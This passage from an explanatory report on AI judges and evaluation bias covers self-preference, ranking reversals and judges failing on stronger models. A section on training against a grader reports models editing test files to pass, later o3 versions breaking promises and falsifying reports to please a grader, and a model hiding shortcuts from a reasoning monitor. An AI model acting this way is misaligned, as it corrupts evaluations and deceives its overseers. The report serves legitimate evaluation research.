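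The case in the second row is a practical problem because a student model can acquire a judge's tendencies through an intermediate model, and few developers publish the sources of their training data. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, with no safe threshold, and was generally larger for the smallest students in a model family.

Other results from Li and colleagues are consistent with the view that judges favour familiar text without recognising its author. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. A small text classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers did contain clear traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from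 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

The leakage score does not include a measure of true quality, so it shows how far two judges disagree but not which one is wrong. Three people compared the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their judgements, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least. The sample is small, but it suggests that some judges were more biased than others.

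A score near zero is also ambiguous. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage towards their own students when paired with each other, at −0.1 per cent for Mistral and 1.7 per cent for Qwen. They may have judged fairly, but if they write in similar ways, each could overrate both students by the same amount and the score would still be near zero. A comparison with a student of neither model, checked by people, could distinguish these cases.

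### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated evaluator called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model can find errors in the grader that no fixed set of candidates would reveal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on programming tasks and rewarded solutions that passed automated tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. The tests may still be accurate for a model that doesn't edit them, but a pass from either of these models is weak evidence that its program works.

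Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether such training also makes a model more inclined to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. They examined four successive versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

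The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a model told in the prompt what the grader wants might recognise the test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy uses its grader's supposedly preferred style more than the other copy does, the model gives the grader more weight than the users. The researchers ran this test for three coding styles and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

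On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in all three contests involving it. Results changed comparatively little in contests that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

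The same method produced a larger effect in tests of honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The latest version broke it 87 per cent of the time if its documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9 per cent of the time if they described leaders who want finished tasks and a grader that rewards honesty. For the earliest version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

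The preferences in Højmark and colleagues' documents were fictional, and the tests recorded how the model behaved, not whether an evaluator scored it correctly. One training run also cannot show how common the change is. But a model that follows its grader more closely may be more likely to exploit any fault it finds in the grader. If that happens, the evaluator will overrate later versions more than earlier ones, and part of the apparent progress during training will be false.

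Google has described a case in which training changed what an evaluator could detect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The detailed figures, from a small run that was not part of any released model, are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong.

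During that run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 per cent. Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

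Based on the figures, a monitor that rejects every output whose reasoning mentions a shortcut would have a specificity for shortcuts of at most 0.89 at the start of the run and 0.64 at the end. A developer who checked this monitor on the early version would overestimate how well it works on the later one. The figures do not measure how accurately Google's graders scored the final answers.

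## How unequal errors change rankings of leading models

Training a system against a grader is one of several ways a judge can become more lenient towards one system than another. Such a judge can rank the worse of two systems first even if it grades most outputs from both correctly.

### How the worse system comes out ahead

Suppose system A answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and system B answers 65 per cent. The judge passes 90 per cent of A's correct answers and rejects 80 per cent of its wrong ones. It is more lenient with B, passing 95 per cent of the correct answers and rejecting 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

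| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of verdicts that are right | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| System B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.7575 |
| System B with A's error rates | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.655 |

The judge is right about 87 per cent of A's answers and 83 per cent of B's, but it scores B almost seven points above A. All of B's advantage comes from wrong answers that the judge passes, which make up 14 of every 100 answers from B but only 6 of every 100 from A. If the judge made errors on B at the same rates as on A, A would still come out ahead, though its true lead of 5 points would shrink to 3.5 (last row).

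Li's formula for two versions of one AI system also gives the condition for a sign error between two different systems. Compared with A's error rates, those on B add an amount D to B's score:

D = θ_B × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) + (1 − θ_B) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)

If A is the better system and J_A is the judge's Youden's J on A, the judge ranks B first whenever

D > J_A × (θ_A − θ_B)

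In the example, D is 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.1025, and the right-hand side is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. With these error rates, A would have to be almost 15 points more accurate than B for their measured scores to be equal.

A judge that agrees closely with people is sure to rank two systems correctly only when the gap between their true scores is large. Its errors can shift a system's score by at most the share of that system's outputs it misjudges, so the order is certain only if the true gap exceeds the sum of the two systems' shares. That sum is 30 points in the example. Even if a judge assesses 97 per cent of each system's outputs correctly, the right order is guaranteed only for gaps above six points.

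### Why small leads are easy to reverse

As two systems get closer in quality, the right-hand side of the condition shrinks, but D does not. Suppose B is right 65 per cent of the time, J_A is 0.70 and the judge's specificity is the same for both systems. The judge's sensitivity would have to be almost 11 points higher on B to overturn a ten-point lead for A, but only 1.1 points higher to overturn a one-point lead. A validation study would need more than 5,000 labelled correct answers from each system to reliably detect a difference that small.

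Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured how much harder close comparisons are for real evaluators. They compared the rankings from popular automated benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with similar benchmark scores. The table gives Kendall's tau for three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
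|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

A tau of 0.20 means that the benchmark orders about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Researchers presenting a new training method typically report an improvement of roughly two points on these benchmarks. The high figure that made the benchmark seem trustworthy comes mostly from much easier comparisons than the ones people use it for.

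Unequal errors only partly explain this drop. Chatbot Arena's own ranking is uncertain for closely matched models, so even a perfect evaluator would score lower on those pairs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also compare every model with one fixed opponent, which loses information if that opponent is much stronger or weaker than the models being tested. When Xu and colleagues ranked models by human votes against a single opponent, the correlation with the full human ranking was below 0.6 for each of the ten opponents they tried.

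### More outputs remove noise but not bias

The usual response to a close result is to judge more outputs, but this doesn't change the evaluator's error rates. In the example with systems A and B, a test with 100 answers per system would put A first about 14 per cent of the time, by luck. With 1,000 answers per system, that chance falls below 0.1 per cent, so the larger test is almost certain to give the wrong result. Accurate human labels would put A first about 78 per cent of the time with 100 answers per system and 99 per cent of the time with 1,000.

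Margins of error on leaderboards often account only for random variation. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 ranked second under one judge, with a win rate of 79.0 per cent (±2 points), and eighth under another, with 49.1 per cent (±2.5 points). Changing the judge moved its win rate by about 30 points, more than ten times either margin.

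Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much of a metric's ranking error comes from bias and how much from noise. They treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but steady. Their data included 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019. They repeatedly resampled the ratings to estimate how many pairs each metric would still misorder with unlimited outputs and noise-free human ratings.

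BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a translation is to a human one, ordered 10.2 per cent of pairs differently from the human ranking. Bias accounted for 8.6 points of this. BLEU ordered 14.1 per cent differently, and bias accounted for 12.7 points. On summaries, the word-overlap metric ROUGE ordered 29.6 per cent of pairs differently, and bias accounted for 29.4 points. A larger test set would have improved these rankings very little.

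A biased metric can still be better than a small human study. Across the translation data, BERTScore was as accurate as a study with 600 human ratings per system. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 human ratings, even if the raters make no random errors. The five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were within three points of each other. Wei and Jia conclude that metrics have an advantage over people when systems are close in quality.

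That conclusion holds only if the metric's bias is smaller than the gap. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in over half of the pairs where human ratings did not, but significance means only that repeating the evaluation would probably produce the same result. The judge's scores in the example would also differ significantly between A and B, with the wrong system ahead. Wei and Jia's comparison also assumes that the human ratings are unbiased, although professional linguists and paid online raters score translations differently.

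### Good single verdicts and good rankings

A judge that is poor on single outputs can still rank systems well if its error rates are the same for each system, because equal error rates preserve their order. Suppose another judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60 on both A and B. It is right about only 67 per cent of the answers, but it scores A at 0.61 and B at 0.595, which is the correct order. However, it would need many more outputs than a more accurate judge, almost 6,000 from each system, to get the order right 95 per cent of the time.

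This guarantee applies to pass/fail verdicts. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that with three or more grades, a judge that treats every system identically can still rank them wrongly. Suppose the true grades are 0, 1 and 2, and the judge gives them average scores of 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8, so it barely distinguishes adequate answers from excellent ones. One system's answers are half 0s and half 2s, with a true average of 1.0. Another's are 90 per cent 1s and 10 per cent 0s, with a true average of 0.9. The judge gives the first system an average of 1.0 and the second 1.46.

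Gera and Boni tested how well 48 judges ranked systems. Eight were reward models, which are trained to give each answer a numerical score, and the other 40 came from prompting ten general language models in four ways each. The judges scored answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. The best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's, so it put 8 or 9 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as much larger language models. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests choices between single answers, were not always better at ranking systems.

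Two traits helped explain the difference. The first is how much a judge exaggerates the gap between strong and weak systems. When people preferred one system in about 80 per cent of comparisons, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90 per cent. This exaggeration keeps the systems in the same order and makes that order easier to detect with few outputs. Judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55. The second trait is how unevenly a judge's remaining errors are spread across systems. More uneven errors tended to go with worse rankings, with a correlation of −0.56.

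Many judges made the same system-specific errors. Most of them overrated Athene-70B, a model from Nexusflow, and often put it first. GPT-4-0613, an older OpenAI model, was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Averaging across judges would not remove these shared errors. However, people and judges saw different prompts, so some of the differences in ranking could come from the prompts rather than the judges.

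### The same votes with five judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this problem by giving judges the same answers that people had voted on. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. The data are 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote, covering nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Five models judged every comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. When a judge's two verdicts differed, Han and Kim recorded a tie for that judge.

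In the table, kappa measures agreement with individual votes and tau measures agreement with the human ranking. The last column covers the 23 pairs with a statistically clear winner in the human votes. It shows how many clear results the judge gave for these pairs and how many of those results matched the votes.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Clear results that match the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
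| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim predicted that the rankings would be accurate despite low agreement on single verdicts, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was only 0.67. A tau of 0.89 means that two of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means fifteen. The median kappa of 0.22 somewhat understates agreement on single verdicts, because Han and Kim excluded human ties but allowed judges to return them. Every tied verdict, between 12 and 22 per cent of the total, therefore counted as a disagreement.

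Someone without human labels might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges: Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80 per cent of a single judge's clear results matched the votes, compared with 90 per cent of the results on which two judges agreed. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. When Haiku or Flash-Lite was paired with Luna, the two judges agreed on eight results, seven of them right, and the other 15 pairs had no result. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not improve accuracy, because both gave the same 22 correct results and the same wrong one.

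Agreement between two judges doesn't show that a result is right, because both can make the same error. Checking whether they agree can reveal that a judge is unreliable, but requiring agreement leaves most comparisons undecided.

The study also tested whether more verdicts would help. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result with 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet did not stably match the human result on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On some of these pairs, the judge preferred the other system, so more verdicts would only confirm that preference.

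### Preferences for particular providers

Han and Kim also compared how judges and voters scored each company's systems. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems 10 and 7 points higher than voters did, and Google's Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 15.5 points higher. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower than voters did. OpenAI's Luna scored Anthropic's systems almost 25 points higher and showed no clear preference for its own company. Self-preference or family preference can't explain all of these patterns, and the study doesn't establish the causes.

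Some of these differences probably come from judges exaggerating the gaps between systems, not from favouritism. Voters ranked the two Google systems first and fourth, the two OpenAI systems second and third, and the three Anthropic systems last. A judge that exaggerates those gaps will raise Google and OpenAI and lower Anthropic, as both Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Flash-Lite raised OpenAI's systems by 12.5 points, nearly as much as Google's, and Haiku raised Google's by 12.6. Flash-Lite raised the systems of its own company, Google, only about three points more than Haiku did.

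Random errors alone don't explain the scores from Luna and Opus. Such errors would pull all systems towards the middle, which fits Luna's high scores for Anthropic and low scores for Google. But Luna also marked down the Mistral and Alibaba systems by 12.5 and 14.5 points, although voters had placed them in the middle. Opus and Sonnet marked them down by similar amounts and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. A developer who used Opus to choose between Claude Opus 4 and a Mistral model could easily make a different choice than Arena's users would.

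### What the votes can and cannot settle

The votes record what users liked, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about correctness. Han and Kim suggest that larger judges may give more weight to accuracy and less to presentation, but they did not test this.

A single vote is also an unreliable label. When Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8 per cent of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened only 3.5 per cent of the time. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse. The second explanation probably matters a lot, because when results were averaged over each pair, the three judges shared only one error in 23. In a separate analysis that Han and Kim cite, Arena found that voters agreed with only 60.6 per cent of the unanimous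 verdicts of twelve AI judges.

Tau is also imprecise with only nine systems. Each judge's tau was within the range that random disagreements could produce at that judge's overall level of agreement, so the rankings alone do not prove that errors were unequal. The scores by company are better evidence of unequal errors. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results, and the measured benefit of using two judges depends on Luna. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, for a reason they describe as logistical.

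Changing the judge also affects rankings outside Arena's data. In marketing writing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that a new judge often reordered the models. Correlations between AI and human rankings were typically 0.35 or lower. One AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated Llama 3 405B relatively highly.

### Automated rankings that come close to the votes

Other results are much more favourable. They use the Elo scale, originally from chess, on which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

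1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths written as points. A 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4 per cent.

In July 2026, Arena described AutoEval, which ranks new models on its site before enough people have voted on them. The new model answers a sample of real user prompts, and AutoEval pairs each answer with one from an existing model. A reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that users would prefer the new model's. AutoEval then combines these probabilities with the human votes on other models to calculate the new model's rating.

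To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank more than 40 models that came out later. The correlation between this ranking and the one from live votes was above 0.98. AutoEval chose the right model in over 90 per cent of pairs more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. When two models were within 5 points of each other, even the live votes could not show which was better. A 5-point lead means winning 50.7 per cent of the time, so it would take roughly 18,500 direct votes between two models for the lead to exceed the usual margin of error.

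This is strong evidence that an evaluator can rank unfamiliar models well, because the models were not in the training data. The evidence applies to the preferences of Arena's users, which the reward model was trained to predict, and to models released within about three months of the last training votes. Arena also has a commercial interest in the result. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. According to the research firm Sacra, AI labs use that service to test models before release, so Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks.

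Kargi and Salinas obtained good results with ordinary AI judges. Eight open models each graded about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The researchers first recorded each comparison as a win, loss or tie and fitted ratings to these results. The order of the models was mostly right, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 45.9 points.

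The main problem was again exaggeration. Judges overrated the strongest quarter of models by about 40 points on average and underrated the weakest quarter by about 61. Kargi and Salinas trace this to the way a win counts the same whether the scores are 9 to 8 or 8 to 2. They therefore replaced each win or loss with a probability calculated from the difference in scores:

probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × score difference))

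A small β means that even a large difference in scores is only weak evidence. The researchers estimated β using only human votes that did not involve the model they were rating. This reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points but barely changed the order of the models.

An average error of 17.9 points is small compared with the range of scores across a whole leaderboard but large compared with the gaps between the top models. If errors are independent and roughly normal, an evaluator with this average error would reverse the order of about 38 per cent of pairs of models 10 points apart, 6 per cent of pairs 50 points apart and almost none 100 points apart. The researchers' 90 per cent intervals for a single model are typically between 74 and 143 points wide, depending on the judge.

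Much of the remaining error is common to all the judges or comes from the human votes. On a shared set of comparisons, single judges had an average error of 18.5 points after calibration. Averaging the calibrated probabilities of all eight judges reduced the error to 15.9 points. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 6.5.

### Gap size and the choice of judge

The favourable tests cover many models of very different strength, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Kargi and Salinas repeated their analysis on the same public release of votes that Han and Kim used, but with 52 models instead of nine. Six of their seven judges had rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.94 before calibration. With Han and Kim's nine models, the rank correlation was 0.78 for Opus and Sonnet and 0.22 for Luna. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so the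 number of models is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

Small gaps alone do not explain Han and Kim's results. In all 23 pairs with a clear human winner, the winner's measured win rate was at least 60 per cent, or about 70 Elo points. Chance will have inflated some of those margins, since each is based on little more than 100 votes. But AutoEval was right about every pair more than 15 points apart, whereas Opus, Sonnet and Luna each gave clear results for the wrong system on pairs with much larger gaps.

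The choice of judge therefore matters. AutoEval's reward model was trained on millions of votes from the same population of users that later ranked the new models, while Han and Kim's judges were general models given only a short prompt. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters well without special training, but a developer could not have known from their size or general ability to choose them over Opus. A developer can test judges by collecting human votes on a few pairs of systems and checking which judge reproduces the results.

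A judge that passes this test can still make new errors on models that arrive later. Kargi and Salinas checked this by setting three cutoff dates in May 2025 and calibrating the judges only on models and votes from before each cutoff. For models that appeared after the cutoff, the average error was 25.1 points and the typical 90 per cent interval was 129 points wide. The intervals contained the human rating 93 per cent of the time, close to the stated 90 per cent, but they were too wide to tell most leading models apart.

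## Judging systems as capable as the judge or more capable

Models that appear after a judge is validated are usually more capable than those in the validation data, and some are more capable than the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes scalable oversight as reliable supervision of AI systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. If AI judges are to do part of this supervision, it matters how their error rates change as the systems they evaluate improve.

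Better systems also make those error rates harder to measure, because a researcher needs bad outputs to estimate specificity. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 labelled outputs contain only about 50 bad ones. If the judge's specificity is near 0.5, the margin of error on that estimate is 14 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 7,700 labelled outputs.

There are three main reasons to expect a judge to do worse on stronger systems:

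- Stronger systems make mistakes that are harder to spot.
- Judges are unreliable on questions they could not answer themselves, and stronger systems answer more of those correctly.
- Capable models tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge may accept a strong system's wrong answers because it would have given them too.

When a system is at least as capable as its judge, the judge's errors could distort scores in either direction. Mistakes that are hard to spot, or that the judge would also make, lower the judge's specificity and make the system look better than it is. A judge that cannot solve the problem may also reject correct answers, which makes the system look worse.

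### Mistakes by stronger systems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the system and of the judge separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both systems and judges. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions 64 times. The judges then assessed eight of each model's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

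Strong and weak models fail on different problems, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore measured specificity only on problems that every model answered incorrectly at least once, and sensitivity only on problems that every model answered correctly at least once.

Sensitivity was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1 as the system under test became stronger, while specificity fell sharply. Given the same instructions and the same set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model.

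The table shows what this could mean in use. The specificities are the measured ones, while the accuracies and sensitivities are invented.

| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate | Wrong answers passed, per 1,000 outputs | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 160 | 26% |
| Stronger system | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 166 | 18% |

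The stronger system makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 outputs and the weaker one makes 500, yet the judge misses slightly more mistakes from the stronger one. Filtering with this judge cuts the share of wrong answers from 50 to 26 per cent for the weaker system, but only from 20 to 18 per cent for the stronger one. Someone who had validated the judge on the weaker system would expect it to catch 136 of the stronger system's 200 mistakes, but it would catch only 34.

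In this example, the judge's errors favour the better system, so the ranking stays correct and the judged lead is about 32 points instead of 30. The drop in specificity mainly harms people who rely on the judge to catch mistakes. With these miss rates, a stronger system has to make fewer than 39 per cent as many mistakes as the weaker one for fewer of them to go undetected. Users of a more accurate new model therefore won't necessarily meet fewer undetected errors.

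Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may be partly due to family preference or shared mistakes. Those can't account for all of it, because Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subjects and with nearly all the judges, including those from other developers. The pattern also held for models that reason at length before answering and for a larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

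The researchers' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound. A judge can therefore miss more of a strong model's errors even if it doesn't favour that model. Surface errors became less frequent as models improved, but the researchers counted them with another AI judge, which may also have overlooked more errors in the stronger models' solutions.

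Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as judges to filter solutions. GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller judge shrank as the system under test became stronger, and filtering with either judge improved strong systems' accuracy by at most about ten points. Weaker systems gained more from filtering. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B but was 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

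These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe today's judges. But the systems being judged are stronger now too, and nothing in the study suggests that a judge's specificity stays fixed as they improve.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people label chatbot answers as correct or incorrect, then compared AI judges' verdicts with those labels. Judges did much worse on questions they had failed to answer correctly themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high.

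A judge's average accuracy can hide how much worse it does on questions it cannot solve. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 95 per cent of the time on questions it can solve and 60 per cent of the time on the rest. If it can solve 80 per cent of the questions on a test, its overall accuracy is 88 per cent. On a harder test where it can solve only 30 per cent, its accuracy falls to about 70 per cent. Developers usually replace a test once models do well on it, so if they keep the same judge, they should expect accuracy closer to the second figure.

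One cause is that judges often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. In the extreme case, a judge solves 80 per cent of the questions correctly and passes only answers that match its own. A perfect system would score 80 per cent, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100 per cent despite getting a fifth of the questions wrong. Such a judge could not detect that a system had become more accurate than the judge itself.

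Real judges are less rigid than that, but Zhou and colleagues found the same mechanism in them. Judges recognised correct solutions less often as problems became harder. On hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1 per cent of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution. The other wrongful rejections must have had different causes, or involved mistakes that the researchers' automatic check missed. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges rejected wrong solutions.

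Across all problems, models that solved more were also better judges, as Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found in their tests of self-preference. But the relationship depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved between 10 and 30 per cent of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, so Youden's J was only 0.30. On hard reasoning questions, balanced accuracy was below 0.5, so judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Choosing the most capable judge available is therefore sensible for ordinary questions, but in this study it helped little on the questions where oversight is hardest.

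Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. The judge can then compare other answers with this reference instead of solving the problem itself. Qwen 2.5 7B with good human-written references agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by an AI model. The reference has to be correct, since a judge that relies on a wrong one will reject correct answers.

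Reference answers work for systems more capable than the judge, as long as people can still solve the problems. A teacher who knows the answers to an exam can write them down once, and the judge can use them to grade every system, however capable. No one can write a reference answer for a problem that no person has solved. References are also less useful when many different answers would be acceptable, as with a business plan or legal advice.

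*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a small test based on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. Another AI model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This fits the claim that models grade badly where they answer badly, but the AI grader may instead have applied different standards from the examiners, and three systems are too few to show which explanation is right.

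### Mistakes that models share

A judge can give a wrong verdict because it makes the same mistake as the system. Suppose a system gets 10 of 100 four-option questions wrong and the judge, answering alone, gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will also get about 2 of those 10 questions wrong, and will choose the same wrong option as the system on fewer than one, on average. If the judge instead chooses the same wrong option on 5 of the 10 and trusts its own answers, it will pass half of the system's mistakes. The judge's accuracy is 80 per cent in both cases, so a test of the judge alone could not distinguish between the two.

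Accurate models agree with each other simply by being right, so agreement alone does not measure how similar their mistakes are. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate must agree on at least 80 per cent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) therefore introduces a measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. CAPA uses the formula for kappa, with this expected agreement in place of chance agreement.

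If the two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The term a₁a₂ is the chance that both are right. The other term is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 four-option questions. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. They choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10, so they agree on 76 questions in total. Their accuracies alone would predict about 65, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31.

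The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Two models that split their probability between the same two options count as more similar than two that split it between different ones.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity affects verdicts. One of their judges, Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of at least 38 models, which ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Self-preference could be an extreme case, since the model most similar to a judge is the judge itself.

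They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A strong judge may therefore share more blind spots with the strong systems it has to assess than with the weaker systems used to validate it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than they would have by chance. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more errors in common, but large, accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A judge from another company is therefore a reasonable precaution against family preference, but it is less independent than its different origin suggests.

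Some of this similarity could come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that finds the true answer is marked wrong in the same way, and these questions make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes as models improve. Suppose 3 per cent of the keys are wrong and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions. They would account for 7.5 per cent of its recorded mistakes if it scores 60 per cent, but 30 per cent if it scores 90 per cent. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong option, which would attract models with nothing else in common. In that case the shared mistake is real, and a judge is just as likely to make it.

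Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, where two wrong answers can match exactly, whereas long reports can be wrong in many more ways. Results on other kinds of judging still give some reason for concern. Kargi and Salinas found that averaging eight judges removed far less error than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. Zhou and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which judges were particularly effective on solutions from a different model family, as one would expect if models in the same family share mistakes.

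### When checking is easier than producing

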